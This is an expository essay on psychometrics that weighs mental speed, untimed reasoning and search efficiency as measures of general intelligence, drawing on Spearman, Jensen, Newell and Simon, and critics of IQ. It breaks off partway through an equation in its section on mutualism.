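# Speed on timed tests and search efficiency as measures of general intelligence

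## What intelligence tests measure and what it means to search a problem

An intelligence test is a set of mental tasks, such as defining words, repeating strings of digits or completing patterns, that psychologists use to compare people's ability to reason, solve problems and learn. Schools, employers and armies have relied on such tests for more than a century. Many of the tests are timed, and psychologists have argued for most of that period over whether answering quickly is a sign of intelligence. Researchers in a separate tradition, which grew out of early work on computer programs, describe thinking as a search through possibilities and focus more on how much searching a solver avoids.

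Most intelligence testing is based on the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the early twentieth century, the British psychologist Charles Spearman gave people dozens of different tests and found that the scores always correlated positively if the sample was large enough. A correlation (r) is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Practice and Theory of Intelligence Testing* gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for pairs of mental tests. Even tests that seem to have little in common, such as vocabulary and short-term memory, correlate.

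Spearman concluded that every mental test draws to some extent on one common factor, which he called g, for general intelligence. He extracted it with factor analysis, a procedure he invented. In its simplest form, factor analysis treats each score as the sum of a part that depends on g and a part peculiar to the test. If test A correlates 0.7 with g, test B correlates 0.6 with g, and the two tests share nothing else, then A and B should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Factor analysis works backwards from the table of observed correlations to find the links to g that best reproduce it. To estimate one person's g, psychologists average that person's scores over many varied tests, so that the peculiarities of each test tend to cancel out. Factor analysis can show that a common factor fits the scores, but not what that factor consists of, and much of the dispute about speed is over this question.

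Raymond Cattell, who had studied under Spearman, thought g was two abilities. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. Crystallized intelligence is the ability to use knowledge already acquired, such as the meaning of "regatta". The two correlate, but fluid ability typically peaks between the ages of 20 and 25, while crystallized ability keeps growing until about 50 or later.

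An IQ score shows how a person's test performance ranks against that of others the same age. IQ was originally a quotient. Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who adapted the first French intelligence test for Americans, divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Publishers of modern tests instead test a large sample and scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average, is 15 points. About 68 percent of people then score between 85 and 115, and about 95 percent between 70 and 130. Because the scale is a ranking, an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the ability of an IQ of 70. Researchers who compare two groups often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups' averages in standard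 deviations, so a d of 0.2 is 3 IQ points.

### Speed tests and power tests

A speed test is a test with easy items, scored by how many the test-taker finishes in the time allowed. One example is Number Checking, a section of the Army Beta, an American military test from the First World War. Recruits had three minutes to look at 50 pairs of numbers, such as 74193026 and 74193206, and mark the pairs that differed. Almost anyone could get all of them right with enough time, so the section was hard only because of the time limit.

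A power test has items of increasing difficulty and enough time for everyone to attempt them all, and the score is the number solved. The best-known example is Raven's Progressive Matrices. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) treats it as the most representative test of fluid intelligence. Each item shows a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the figure that completes it. This requires finding the rules behind the grid, and a person who cannot find them gains little from extra time. In an easy item, the number of dots might grow by one from left to right. In a hard one, several rules might apply at once, with the shape changing along the rows, the shading changing down the columns, and a third element appearing only where its two neighbours differ.

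Harold Gulliksen, an American specialist in test theory, formalized the two definitions in 1950, but almost no real test is a pure case of either. A reasoning test with a time limit mixes the two, since a low score may come from items the person could not solve or from items the person never reached. As early as the 1920s, *Procedures in employment psychology*, Bingham and Freyd's manual for recruiters, warned that a test with items of rising difficulty measures speed and level of ability together. The popular Wechsler tests mix them in another way, by adding scores from short speed tests to scores from reasoning and vocabulary tests to produce a single IQ.

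Speededness is the degree to which a time limit affects scores on a test. Gulliksen proposed measuring it by counting each person's unreached items and total errors, which include both wrong answers and unreached items, and then dividing the standard deviation of unreached items across all test-takers by the standard deviation of total errors. The ratio is 0 on a pure power test, where everyone reaches every item, and 1 on a pure speed test, where every error is an unreached item. Gulliksen advised treating a test with a ratio under 0.10 as mainly a power test.

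The index works badly on real tests. People who reach fewer items have fewer chances to be wrong, which can push the ratio above 1. Worse, when wrong answers carry no penalty, people who are running out of time will guess at the remaining items. This leaves no blanks, so even on a badly rushed test they seem to have had enough time. Daniel Jurich reviews these problems in a chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020), and the same objection applies to simpler rules of thumb that count how many people finish.

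### How the clock came in

The first modern intelligence test, which Alfred Binet and Théophile Simon published in France in 1905, put little emphasis on speed. An examiner tested one child at a time to find pupils who were not getting enough out of ordinary lessons. Binet saw intelligence as a collection of loosely related abilities rather than a single underlying one.

Time limits became important when psychologists began to test people in groups, because a group has to start and stop together. In 1917 the United States Army needed to assess hundreds of thousands of recruits, so it commissioned the Army Alpha for men who read English and the Army Beta for men who did not. In *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test*, Warne, Burton and colleagues (2019) count 483,469 men who took the Beta between April 1918 and January 1919. In *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*,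 Ackerman (2022) judges that speed entered group testing more for efficiency than for theoretical reasons, although some theorists of the period, including Edward Thorndike, held that the faster of two equally accurate people is more intelligent.

The history of the Beta's time limits bears Ackerman out. In trials, the Army's psychologists allowed between two and five minutes for each section. Literate men who took both tests then did better on the Beta than on the Alpha, so the psychologists wanted a harder test, and cutting the time was the easiest way to get one. The final limits ran from 1 minute 45 seconds to 3 minutes. The clock did a job that harder items could have done. (Warne and colleagues suspect that the change improved the test by accident, because they count mental speed as a component of intelligence.)

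After World War I, data seemed to show that the time limit did no harm. In 1923 Ruch and Koerth gave the Army Alpha to 122 people, who wrote in black pencil for the standard time, in blue for the same time again, and in red for as long as they wanted. Scores at the standard limit correlated at 0.966 with scores at double time and at 0.945 with untimed scores. If extra time barely changes the order of people, a tester who only wants to rank them can save time by keeping the limit.

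But the experiment had a flaw, which Davidson and Carroll pointed out in 1945. The black-pencil answers counted towards both the timed and untimed scores unless the person changed them. Because these answers made up most of the untimed score, the two scores were bound to correlate well. Davidson and Carroll collected timed scores, untimed scores and finishing times, and ran a factor analysis on them. Untimed scores and finishing speed fell on two uncorrelated factors, and timed scores depended on both. This is better evidence than the coloured-pencil experiment provided, and by the middle of the century most measurement researchers had accepted that speed and ability are different.

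Testing practice changed much less. Time limits reduce spending on rooms and supervisors, and a common limit at least puts everyone under the same conditions. Raven's matrices were meant to be used without a limit, but psychologists now often impose one. Gonthier attributes this to how long untimed testing can take, noting that a few volunteers in his laboratory worked on the problems for over an hour. Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *The myth that slow test-takers are worse students* that timed examinations remain the standard in medicine, from admission to board certification.

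### Problems as mazes

Number Checking and Raven's matrices both produce a count of right answers, which doesn't show how the person reached them. The five mazes in the Army Beta come closer to showing this, because recruits traced their path in pencil, including the dead ends. A maze is therefore a convenient model for search, an idea from outside psychological testing.

In *Human Problem Solving* (1971), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell summarized about fifteen years of writing computer programs that solved puzzles and comparing them with people who thought aloud while solving the same puzzles. In their account, a person who faces a problem works in a problem space, which consists of the possible states of the problem, the moves between them, the limits on those moves, and the goal. In a maze, the states are the places where one can stand, a move is a step to the next place, the walls set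 the limits, and the exit is the goal. Simon and Newell distinguished the problem in the world from the space in which a particular person represents it, since two people can picture the same problem quite differently.

The crudest way out of a maze is blind search, which means trying permitted moves at random with no information about where the goal lies. If every junction offers three ways onward and the exit lies ten junctions deep, at the end of a single correct route, there are 3 to the power 10, or 59,049, routes. A walker who returns to the entrance after each failure and picks again at random will need 59,049 attempts on average. Marking the failed routes only cuts this by about half. With twenty junctions, there are about 3.5 billion routes. In general, B choices at each step and a depth of D steps give B to the power D routes, as Newell and Simon explain in the *1975 ACM Turing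 Award Lecture* (1976). This growth is exponential because each extra step multiplies the number of routes by B.

Searching faster helps little when the number of routes through a maze triples at each junction. A walker who moves ten times as fast can cover ten times as many routes, which extends the search by only about two junctions. Ruling out one of the three ways at each junction, perhaps because it slopes away from the exit, helps much more. With ten junctions, it reduces the number of routes from 59,049 to 1,024, a factor of about 58. With twenty, the reduction is more than three thousandfold.

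People search too slowly to rely on blind search. Simon and Newell estimated from recordings of people thinking aloud that a human solver visits about ten states a minute, one after another. Their example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With five discs, the puzzle has only 243 possible arrangements, but most people find it very difficult.

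With the right information, though, people can solve problems with far bigger search spaces. Simon and Newell's favourite example is the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The other nine letters can be matched to the remaining nine digits in 362,880 ways. Someone who tested five a minute without a break would need seven weeks to try them all, and on average about half that to find the answer. Many people solve it in ten minutes or less by starting with whichever column allows the fewest possibilities. The right-hand column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O again, which can only happen if E is 0, or 9 with a 1 carried in. T is already 0, so E is 9. Continuing in this way settles every letter except N, B and O, mostly without guessing, and leaves only six possible arrangements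 of those three.

This works only because the sum has structure that a solver can detect and use. Newell and Simon made this point in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*. If solutions were scattered at random, like the combination of a well-made safe, no solver could show more intelligence than another, only better luck. Where there is structure, they wrote, intelligence has to "avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". More search was not, in their view, a sign of more intelligence. Chess programs of the 1970s sometimes examined a million branches before a move, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. On this view, something is a problem because it would take a lot of search to solve without intelligence. Search efficiency, a proposed measure of intelligence, builds on this comparison with a blind solver.

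Suppose three people work through a booklet of mazes. Ana finishes the first page in forty seconds, entering a dozen dead ends and backing out of each almost at once. Ben takes three minutes but never enters a dead end. Carla is slower than Ana and makes more wrong turns than Ben, but she solves the last and largest maze, which the other two give up on. A psychologist who thinks intelligence rests on mental speed would rank Ana first. A power test would rank Carla first, and a score for search efficiency on the first page would rank Ben first. They cannot all be the most intelligent, so should intelligence be measured by the time taken, the problems solved or the search avoided?

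## The case that intelligence rests on mental speed

The idea that intelligence rests on mental speed is older than the intelligence test. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded the study of individual differences, believed that sharp senses and quick responses had helped early humans survive, and that both would go with what he called general mental ability. Between 1884 and 1890, he and his assistants tested more than 10,000 people at a London museum. They used a pendulum to time, to a hundredth of a second, how long a visitor took to press a key after a sound or a visual signal. With no intelligence test available, Galton compared the reaction times of people in different occupations. The times hardly differed, and he gave up the inquiry.

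Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist, became the best-known modern advocate of the speed theory. In *Clocking the Mind* (2006), he argues that Galton's data were better than they looked. Galton timed each visitor only once, and single reaction times are so erratic that two from the same person correlate at only about 0.20. Averaging 60 trials raises this to about 0.90. Jensen puts the true correlation between simple reaction time and IQ at about 0.20, and the correlation between IQ and occupational level at about 0.50. Reaction time and occupation should then correlate at about 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. Measurement error multiplies this by the square root of the measure's reliability, here √0.20 or about 0.45, which leaves a correlation below 0.05, small enough to miss easily. In 1985, a team led by Ronald Johnson applied modern statistics to Galton's surviving record sheets and found small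 differences between the occupations, in the direction Galton had expected.

The study that discredited the idea in America had similar flaws. In 1901, Clark Wissler compared the reaction times of Columbia University students with their grades and found a correlation of −0.02. He averaged only three trials per student, and Columbia had already selected its students for ability, which left little variation for reaction time to predict. Textbooks nevertheless cited the result against Galton for half a century.

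Thorndike included speed in his definition of intelligence, along with difficulty and extent (the terms Ackerman lists), so he ranked the faster of two equally accurate people higher. No experiment could refute this definition, because it is a decision about what the word "intelligence" should cover.

Jensen made the riskier claim that mental speed helps to produce g, and his theory is explicitly about the g that psychologists extract from tests with no time pressure. He could therefore accept an untimed Raven's test as a good measure of intelligence. He also didn't expect the most intelligent person to finish every hard problem first. A chess master moves faster against a weak player than against another master, because a game between masters requires more thought. To measure mental speed itself, Jensen wanted tasks so easy that almost everyone gets them right and people differ only in how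 long they take.

### Timing a simple decision

Jensen's favourite task was one that the psychologist W. E. Hick had devised in 1952. In Jensen's version, the person sits at a console with a home button at the bottom and eight more buttons in a semicircle around it. The experimenter leaves one, two, four or all eight of these uncovered. The person holds down the home button with an index finger and hears a beep. After a random wait of one to four seconds, one of the uncovered buttons lights up. The person lifts the finger and touches the lit button to turn it off. The reaction time is the time between the light coming on and the finger lifting. The console separately records how long the finger takes to reach the lit button.

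With one button in view, the person knows where the light will appear, though not when. With two, there is one bit of uncertainty, a bit being the amount of information that cuts uncertainty in half. Four buttons make two bits and eight make three. Hick found that each extra bit adds the same amount of time:

reaction time = a + b × log₂(n)

Here n is the number of possible lights, a is the reaction time with one light, and b is the time each bit adds. College students take 40 to 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) longer with two lights than with one. By Hick's law, going from two lights to four, or from four to eight, should add about the same amount. The travelling time stays nearly constant, which suggests that people decide before they lift their finger.

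In 1964, a German psychologist named Roth proposed that more intelligent people should have a smaller b in Hick's law because they would take in each bit faster. His own data supported the idea, but it has not held up well. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, note that later studies found test scores to be more closely linked to average reaction times than to b, even when the reaction times were for a single light, which involves no choice. Speed is related to intelligence, but Hick's law doesn't explain why.

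The largest review, Sheppard and Vernon's *Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (2008), covers 172 studies and 53,542 people. Higher scorers on intelligence tests react faster, so the correlations between reaction time and intelligence are negative. The review's averages range from −0.22 for reactions to a single signal to −0.40 for a choice among eight. Der and Deary found somewhat stronger correlations in 2,196 people from the Glasgow area. For a single signal, the correlation was −0.27 at age 30, −0.30 at 50 and −0.32 at 69. For a choice among four signals, it was −0.44, −0.47 and −0.53. Pooling the three age groups inflated the four-choice correlation to −0.58, because older people react more slowly and also score lower.

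A weakness of these figures is that Der and Deary's intelligence test gave people ten minutes for 65 items, so being quick helped them on both measures. *Intelligence is not just mental speed* (1996) argues that most intelligence tests have this problem, so it is unsurprising that people who solve many problems within a time limit also make simple decisions fast.

The pattern across tasks also has two possible explanations. In one variant of Jensen's task, three of the eight buttons light up and the person has to touch the one farthest from the other two. This variant adds about 200 milliseconds to the average reaction time and nearly doubles the correlation with IQ. A speed theorist would say that a longer chain of mental operations gives a fast brain more chances to save time. But a harder task also requires abilities other than speed, and the tasks that predict intelligence best look least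 like pure measures of speed.

Another measure, inspection time, removes the need to hurry. Two vertical lines, one twice as long as the other, appear for a fraction of a second before a second figure covers them, and the person says which line was longer, taking as long as they like to answer. A computer shortens the exposure after right answers and lengthens it after wrong ones until it finds the shortest exposure at which the person answers reliably, typically about a tenth of a second. Anderson (2017) explains in *Binet's Error* that this mattered to the theory because critics had objected that reaction-time tasks test how well people balance speed against accuracy, and inspection time seemed to avoid that problem.

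*Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive* (Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1976 experiment that found a correlation of about −0.90 between inspection time and part of an IQ test. Early studies like this one used few people and an unnaturally wide range of ability, both of which can inflate a correlation. Later reviews put the correlation at about −0.3, or −0.5 after statistical corrections, which is still remarkable for a single task in which people only have to compare two lines.

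### How speed could help without a clock

Jensen argues that mental speed correlates with scores on untimed tests because information fades before a slow thinker can finish using it. He describes attention as a single channel with limited capacity. Working memory, which holds information in mind while a person works on it, can keep only about four or five items, and for less than twenty seconds unless the person rehearses them. Rehearsal takes time needed for the rest of the problem, so the process breaks down beyond a certain complexity. In a hard Raven's item with three rules, a slow solver may lose hold of the first rule while working out the third, and starting again leads to the same failure, even with unlimited time.

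Two German psychologists, Lehrl and Fischer, put a similar idea into a formula. Working memory capacity, in bits, equals processing speed, in bits per second, multiplied by the number of seconds that information stays available. Suppose one person processes 15 bits a second and another 12, and both hold information for five seconds. The first can work with 75 bits at once and the second with 60. Only the first could solve a problem that requires holding 70 bits in mind together, however much time the second had. In data that Jensen cites, speed correlated more strongly with g (0.84) than duration did (0.49). Capacity, which is calculated from both, correlated with g at 0.92.

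Jensen also cites an experiment that links reaction times to errors on an untimed test. University students read short statements about the order of the letters A, B and C, then saw the letters and decided as fast as they could whether each statement was true. Children aged eight and nine answered the same 14 types of item on paper with no time limit. The longer the students took on an item, the more children tended to get it wrong, with a correlation of 0.70. This fits the idea that the demands that slow adults down also overload children. But because the correlation is between items rather than people, it shows only that reaction time and error rate both reflect how hard an item is, which could be true even if fast children did no better than slow ones.

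Over the years, small differences in speed could also add up to large differences in knowledge. People learn most words by working out their meaning from context, so someone who does this faster will learn more words from the same reading. In Jensen's example, gifted children about 13 years old reacted as fast on eight tasks as university students seven years older, while children of average ability were slower on all eight. The gifted children and the university students also had nearly the same scores on a college entrance test and an advanced version of Raven's matrices. The comparison fits Jensen's account well, but it can't show that the gifted children's speed came before their other abilities.

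Jensen proposed that the cause lies in the brain, where the readiness of nerve cells to fire rises and falls in waves that are faster in some people than in others. A signal that arrives in a trough has to wait for the next peak, and the wait is shorter in people with faster waves. Their reactions should therefore be steadier as well as quicker, and Jensen thought a person's variability from trial to trial was more fundamental than their average reaction time. He expected the two to correlate almost perfectly over enough trials. Der and Deary found correlations of only 0.47 to 0.58, and once they removed the part of variability that went with the average, what remained had little or no relation to intelligence. Their single-signal test had just 20 trials, too few to measure variability well. Their four-choice test had 40 trials and measured it more reliably, so its results are a better reason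 to doubt this part of the theory.

### Speed as one ability among others

Most psychologists accept speed as an ability, whatever they think of Jensen's theory. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a widely used map of mental abilities, puts g at the top and a small number of broad abilities beneath it, including fluid and crystallized intelligence. Two of these broad abilities are kinds of speed. Processing speed (Gs) covers quick and accurate work on easy clerical tasks such as Number Checking. Decision and reaction speed (Gt) covers tasks such as Hick's.

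Gs and Gt have a place in the model because g alone can't account for how closely speed tests correlate. If two speed tests each correlated at 0.5 with g and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.25. If they were observed to correlate at 0.5, they would have to share something besides g. Factor analysis finds this kind of extra correlation among speed tests. The case for separating Gs from Gt is weaker. *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin* argues that the two differ only in how psychologists test them, with clerical speed usually measured on paper and reaction speed on a computer or special apparatus.

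The model supports Jensen less than it may seem to, because it treats speed as one ability beside fluid intelligence, while he thought speed helped to explain g itself. The two ideas are compatible if the separate factors reflect things like nimble fingers and practice with forms, and a more general kind of speed contributes to g. But people can accept the factors without accepting Jensen's theory. Tsukahara and colleagues point out that some researchers who have classified speed abilities criticize the strong view that mental speed makes people intelligent.

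### Are the correlations too weak?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for. The review's correlations of −0.22 and −0.40 therefore come to about 5 and 16 percent. *Intelligence is not just mental speed* gives 3 to 9 percent for simple laboratory tasks and concludes that speed is only one of the many demands of a test problem. If reaction time does not account for more than four-fifths of the variation in intelligence, it is hard to see how intelligence could rest on speed.

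Speed theorists reply that reaction time is a crude measure because it combines the time taken to see the signal, decide and move the hand. Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, describe two ways of separating these. One is the diffusion model, a mathematical account of simple choices, which assumes that evidence builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. Researchers use the model and the spread of a person's reaction times to estimate how fast evidence builds up, how cautious the person is, and how long seeing and moving take. In several studies, the speed of this buildup correlated with intelligence at 0.60 to 0.90, while the other quantities showed no consistent link.

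The other method uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain waves that follow a signal. Schubert (2017) recorded 122 people in two sessions while they did several reaction-time tasks. The later waves, which reflect evaluating the signal, updating memory and choosing a response, came sooner in more intelligent people, but the early waves, which reflect sensory processing, did not. The timing of the later waves accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in general intelligence.

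This is far stronger evidence than any plain reaction time provides, but it supports a different theory from Jensen's. If some brains ran faster throughout, the early waves should have come sooner too. Instead, the speed of attention and memory seems to matter, so it is fair to ask whether intelligence depends on speed or on attention.

### Does making people faster make them smarter?

Even a perfect correlation would not show whether speed produces intelligence, intelligence produces speed, or something else produces both. One way to test this is to make people faster and see whether their reasoning improves. Schubert and Frischkorn report that when Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues did this with nicotine in 2018, the drug raised mental speed but not intelligence.

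How much this counts against the theory depends on how much faster the drug made people. Suppose a correlation of 0.40 were entirely due to speed causing intelligence, and a drug raised speed by a fifth of a standard deviation. Intelligence should then rise by 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 standard deviations, or about 1.2 IQ points, and most experiments would miss a gain that small. A brief boost also can't make up for the years of slower learning that Jensen uses to explain differences in vocabulary. The experiment does count against the simplest version of the theory, in which extra speed directly improves reasoning. So does another test from the same research group, in which the rate of building up evidence explained almost none of the link between the timing of brain waves and intelligence. Schubert and Frischkorn suspect that intelligence and both kinds of speed depend on how the brain's networks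 are built, which a drug can't easily alter.

Critics also object that people who train on speed tasks get faster at those tasks without improving at others. But practice may teach a trick that helps only with the trained task and leave mental speed unchanged, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. Anderson points out that experience changes performance even on inspection time, and warns against treating a better score as proof of faster processing.

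Studies that follow children as they grow offer more support for Jensen's account. According to Schubert and Frischkorn, some of them support a developmental sequence in which better insulated and better organized nerve fibres lead to faster processing, which leads to a larger working memory, which leads to better reasoning. This is close to the mechanism that Jensen proposed. Tracking which change comes first provides better evidence than a single round of testing, although something else could still drive each step.

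Anderson, who defends speed as the basis of individual differences, doubts that it drives development. In one of his studies, inspection time was more closely related to children's IQ, and reaction time to their mental age. He infers that children of the same age differ in intelligence because they differ in speed, but that they reason better as they grow because they gain control over their thinking. If he is right, the evidence from children's development does not explain why some adults are more intelligent than others.

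### Attention as the rival explanation

The main rival theory gives a much larger role to executive control, or attention control, which is the ability to keep one's mind on a goal and resist distraction. On this view, people who concentrate well both react faster and reason better, so speed and reasoning are correlated without either causing the other. The theory could even explain differences in inspection time, since someone whose mind wanders during a tenth-of-a-second glimpse of the lines will miss them.

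Early evidence for this came from very small experiments reviewed by Tsukahara and colleagues. In 1999, Bors and colleagues tested 31 people and treated mistakes on the longest, easiest exposures as a sign of lapses in attention. When they allowed for these lapses, the correlation between inspection time and IQ weakened from −0.39 to −0.17. Ten years later, Fox and colleagues gave 25 people an inspection-time task while they concentrated on a separate listening task. The usual correlation reversed, and the more intelligent people needed longer exposures. If inspection time measured only the fixed speed of a person's brain, a distraction should not have reversed the correlation.

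Tsukahara and colleagues then ran a more thorough test, using a large set of visual and auditory tasks to measure attention, speed and intelligence. Attention control accounted for the correlation between inspection time and fluid intelligence. Both attention control and inspection time also predicted how much people's accuracy declined as they tried to stay focused, while other measures of processing speed did not. So inspection time, long among the best evidence for the speed theory, seems to depend partly on whether people can keep paying attention.

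The dispute continues because processing speed and attention control are hard to measure separately. Mashburn (2023) contrasts two similar studies that reached opposite conclusions. In 2002, Conway and colleagues found that processing speed did not predict fluid intelligence, while the part of working memory they attributed to attention did. A 2019 study by Frischkorn and colleagues favoured speed. According to Schubert and Frischkorn, the 2019 study also found that average performance on attention tasks mostly reflects general processing speed. If so, a researcher who statistically removes attention control from the link between speed and intelligence may also be removing much of the speed.

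## The case for testing without a clock, and wider doubts about IQ

Both sides of the dispute over speed and attention try to explain people's scores on reasoning tests. But a time limit can change what those scores measure, so psychologists also have to decide whether to set one.

John C. Raven, who published his matrices in 1938, wanted people to take as long as they needed. Gonthier quotes a defence of this design that compares the test to a high-jump contest. The bar starts low and rises, and everyone has to clear the low heights first. If the contest also ended after a fixed time, the best jumpers might never reach the heights that only they could clear. Raven's items also run from easy to hard, so a time limit cuts off the hardest items, where the ablest people would show their ability.

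The comparison is a stronger argument against tight time limits than against generous ones, because strong solvers can get through the easy items quickly and a generous limit would leave them time for the hard ones. A complete case for untimed testing has to explain how even a generous limit could do harm, and Gonthier reviews several ways it might.

### What a time limit can change

On a timed test, the number of items people reach depends on how they plan their time as well as how well they reason. One person may spend minutes on an early item and never see the last five, while another of the same ability reaches every item by hurrying.

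A time limit also makes scores depend partly on speed, as Davidson and Carroll found in 1945. Gonthier adds that timed tests correlate better with other timed tests than with untimed ones. Testing two abilities under time limits can therefore make them look more closely related than they are. Even if speed is part of intelligence, a time limit doesn't add a clean measure of mental speed, because how fast people work under one also depends on their caution, motivation and way of handling pressure.

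Time pressure may also change how people think. In terms of the diffusion model, they may answer on less evidence, which leaves less room for checking. An effective method on Raven's matrices is to work out the missing figure from the grid and then look for it among the eight options. A less demanding method is to try the options in turn and pick one that seems to fit. This can fail on a hard item, where a wrong option may obey two of the three rules. People switch to simpler methods under time pressure in mathematics, and Gonthier thought a similar switch was likely on Raven's matrices, although his experiment did not find it.

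While solving the easy items, people also learn rules that they need again on the hard ones, and they may learn these rules less well if they rush. One study supports this, but everyone in it did the untimed items first and the timed ones second, so it can't show what would happen in an ordinary timed test.

A clock can make people anxious or less interested in the task. In one study, people who did a reasoning task under explicit time pressure rated it less interesting and chose to spend less time on the materials afterwards. Research on decision-making has found that people do worse even when they only feel short of time. Worry may take up working memory that they need for the problem, though psychologists dispute this explanation.

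If these effects lowered everyone's score by the same amount, they wouldn't change the ranking, but they may lower some scores more than others. Young children respond more slowly, so a time limit can exaggerate the gap between them and older children. In some studies, time pressure narrowed the gap between people with large and small working memories, and in others it appeared to widen it.

### How much the limit matters in practice

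The best defence of time limits is that timed and untimed versions of Raven's matrices rank people in much the same order. A reasonable limit mostly cuts off the hardest items, which few people would have solved anyway. Untimed sessions are also hard to arrange for a whole school or company. A tester could save time by using fewer items instead, but a very short test is less reliable and gives people less practice with the rules before the hard items. Gonthier thinks a limit may be the better choice when time is scarce.

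Still, individual scores can change even when the correlation is high. If timed and untimed scores correlate at 0.95, the errors in predicting untimed scores from timed ones have a spread of √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31 standard deviations, which is 4.7 IQ points. About a third of people would have an untimed score further than that from the predicted one. This hardly matters in a study of thousands, but it could decide whether a child gets a place in a programme for gifted pupils, and Gonthier considers time limits risky for that purpose.

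A correlation also can't show a loss that everyone shares. If the time limit lowered everyone's score by two items, the correlation would be perfect, but the test would understate what everyone could do. Gonthier also cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, in which time limits substantially changed how scores on Raven's matrices correlated with other measures. So a time limit is defensible for ranking a large group, but much less so for finding the hardest problem a person can solve. Carla, who was slow but solved a maze that Ana and Ben gave up on, might never reach that maze in a timed test.

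### A score with no zero and no unit

Some objections to IQ apply to both timed and untimed tests. The philosopher George Best complains in Times Higher Education's *Why I ...think intelligence cannot be tested* (2002) that definitions of intelligence favour whatever is easy to measure, such as speed or the number of problems solved. He argues that people also show intelligence by raising new problems, which a test with set questions can't measure.

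Test publishers produce IQ scores by fitting people's ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 100 to 115 may not reflect the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. IQ therefore lacks a true unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of temperature anywhere on the thermometer.

IQ has no true zero either. A score of 0 would be 6.7 standard deviations below the average, and on a perfect bell curve only about one person in 77 billion would score lower. That score would reflect the person's rank and wouldn't mean they had no intelligence. Without a true zero, it makes no sense to say that one mind is twice as intelligent as another. If everyone's reasoning doubled by some measure, the average IQ would still be 100 once publishers rescaled their tests.

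Counting right answers doesn't show how much ability one person has relative to another, because the ratio between their scores depends on which items are in the test. Someone who solves 20 items has twice the score of someone who solves 10, but adding ten easy items that both can solve makes the scores 30 and 20. Reaction times do have a zero and a fixed unit, but someone who reacts in half the time isn't thereby twice as intelligent. The objection is to reading an IQ score as an amount, which many uses of the scores don't require. A school with 30 places only needs to know which 30 applicants rank highest, and researchers can calculate correlations without a true zero.

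### Correlations without a single ability

Some critics also doubt g itself, arguing that mental tests correlate only because psychologists design them to. The blog post *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, argues that the correlations also appear in tests whose designers rejected g. It cites a study in which twins and their families took 42 tests from three separately developed sets, and all 861 correlations between the tests were positive. The post is openly partisan, but its examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that test design alone produces the correlations. A single underlying ability could explain them, but there are other possible explanations.

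In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice throws to imitate test scores and showed that Spearman's evidence was compatible with a general ability but did not require one. His alternative theory was that the mind has many small elements, later called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. In this theory, two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

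For example, suppose each person rolls nine dice once and keeps the results for life. Test A adds up dice 1 to 6, test B adds up dice 4 to 9, and test C adds up dice 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. Each test uses six dice and shares three with each of the others, so every pair of tests correlates at 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. Factor analysis would find one common factor that correlates at about 0.71 with each test (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5), even though no die counts towards all three tests and the nine rolls are independent.

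Spearman had stronger evidence than positive correlations alone. Across a whole table, each correlation was roughly the product of the two tests' links to g, as a single factor requires. Thomson's theory predicts the same pattern. If test A draws at random on 64 percent of the bonds and test B on 36 percent, they will share about 0.64 × 0.36, or 23 percent, of all the bonds. Dividing this by √(0.64 × 0.36) gives an expected correlation of 0.48. Spearman would get the same result by multiplying links to g of 0.8 and 0.6. In Thomson's model, however, 0.8 and 0.6 are the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36, and so reflect how much of the mind each test uses.

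The correlations therefore can't show whether Spearman or Thomson was right. *Measuring mental capacity* compares modern versions of the two models and concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable, even though they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, is unimpressed by Thomson's theory for this reason. He calls it a restatement of Spearman's from another starting point, and notes that Thomson did not present it as a description of how the mind physically works. Even if Thomson's theory is wrong about the mind, it shows that Spearman's inference was unsafe.

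Other evidence could still favour one model. On Thomson's theory, a narrow test should draw on few bonds, but Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g. They also pointed out that people's scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards sometimes correlate only modestly, though the two tasks must overlap heavily. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues are not certain that these findings are robust (*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, 2017).

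### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas developed another alternative, called mutualism, by adapting equations ecologists use for species that benefit each other. A larger vocabulary helps a child follow more explanations and so learn to reason better, which in turn helps the child work out the meaning of more words. Abilities that started out unrelated therefore become correlated as they grow.

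For two abilities, with x as vocabulary and y as reasoning, the equation for the growth of vocabulary is:

growth of x = a × x × (1 − x/L + m × y/L)

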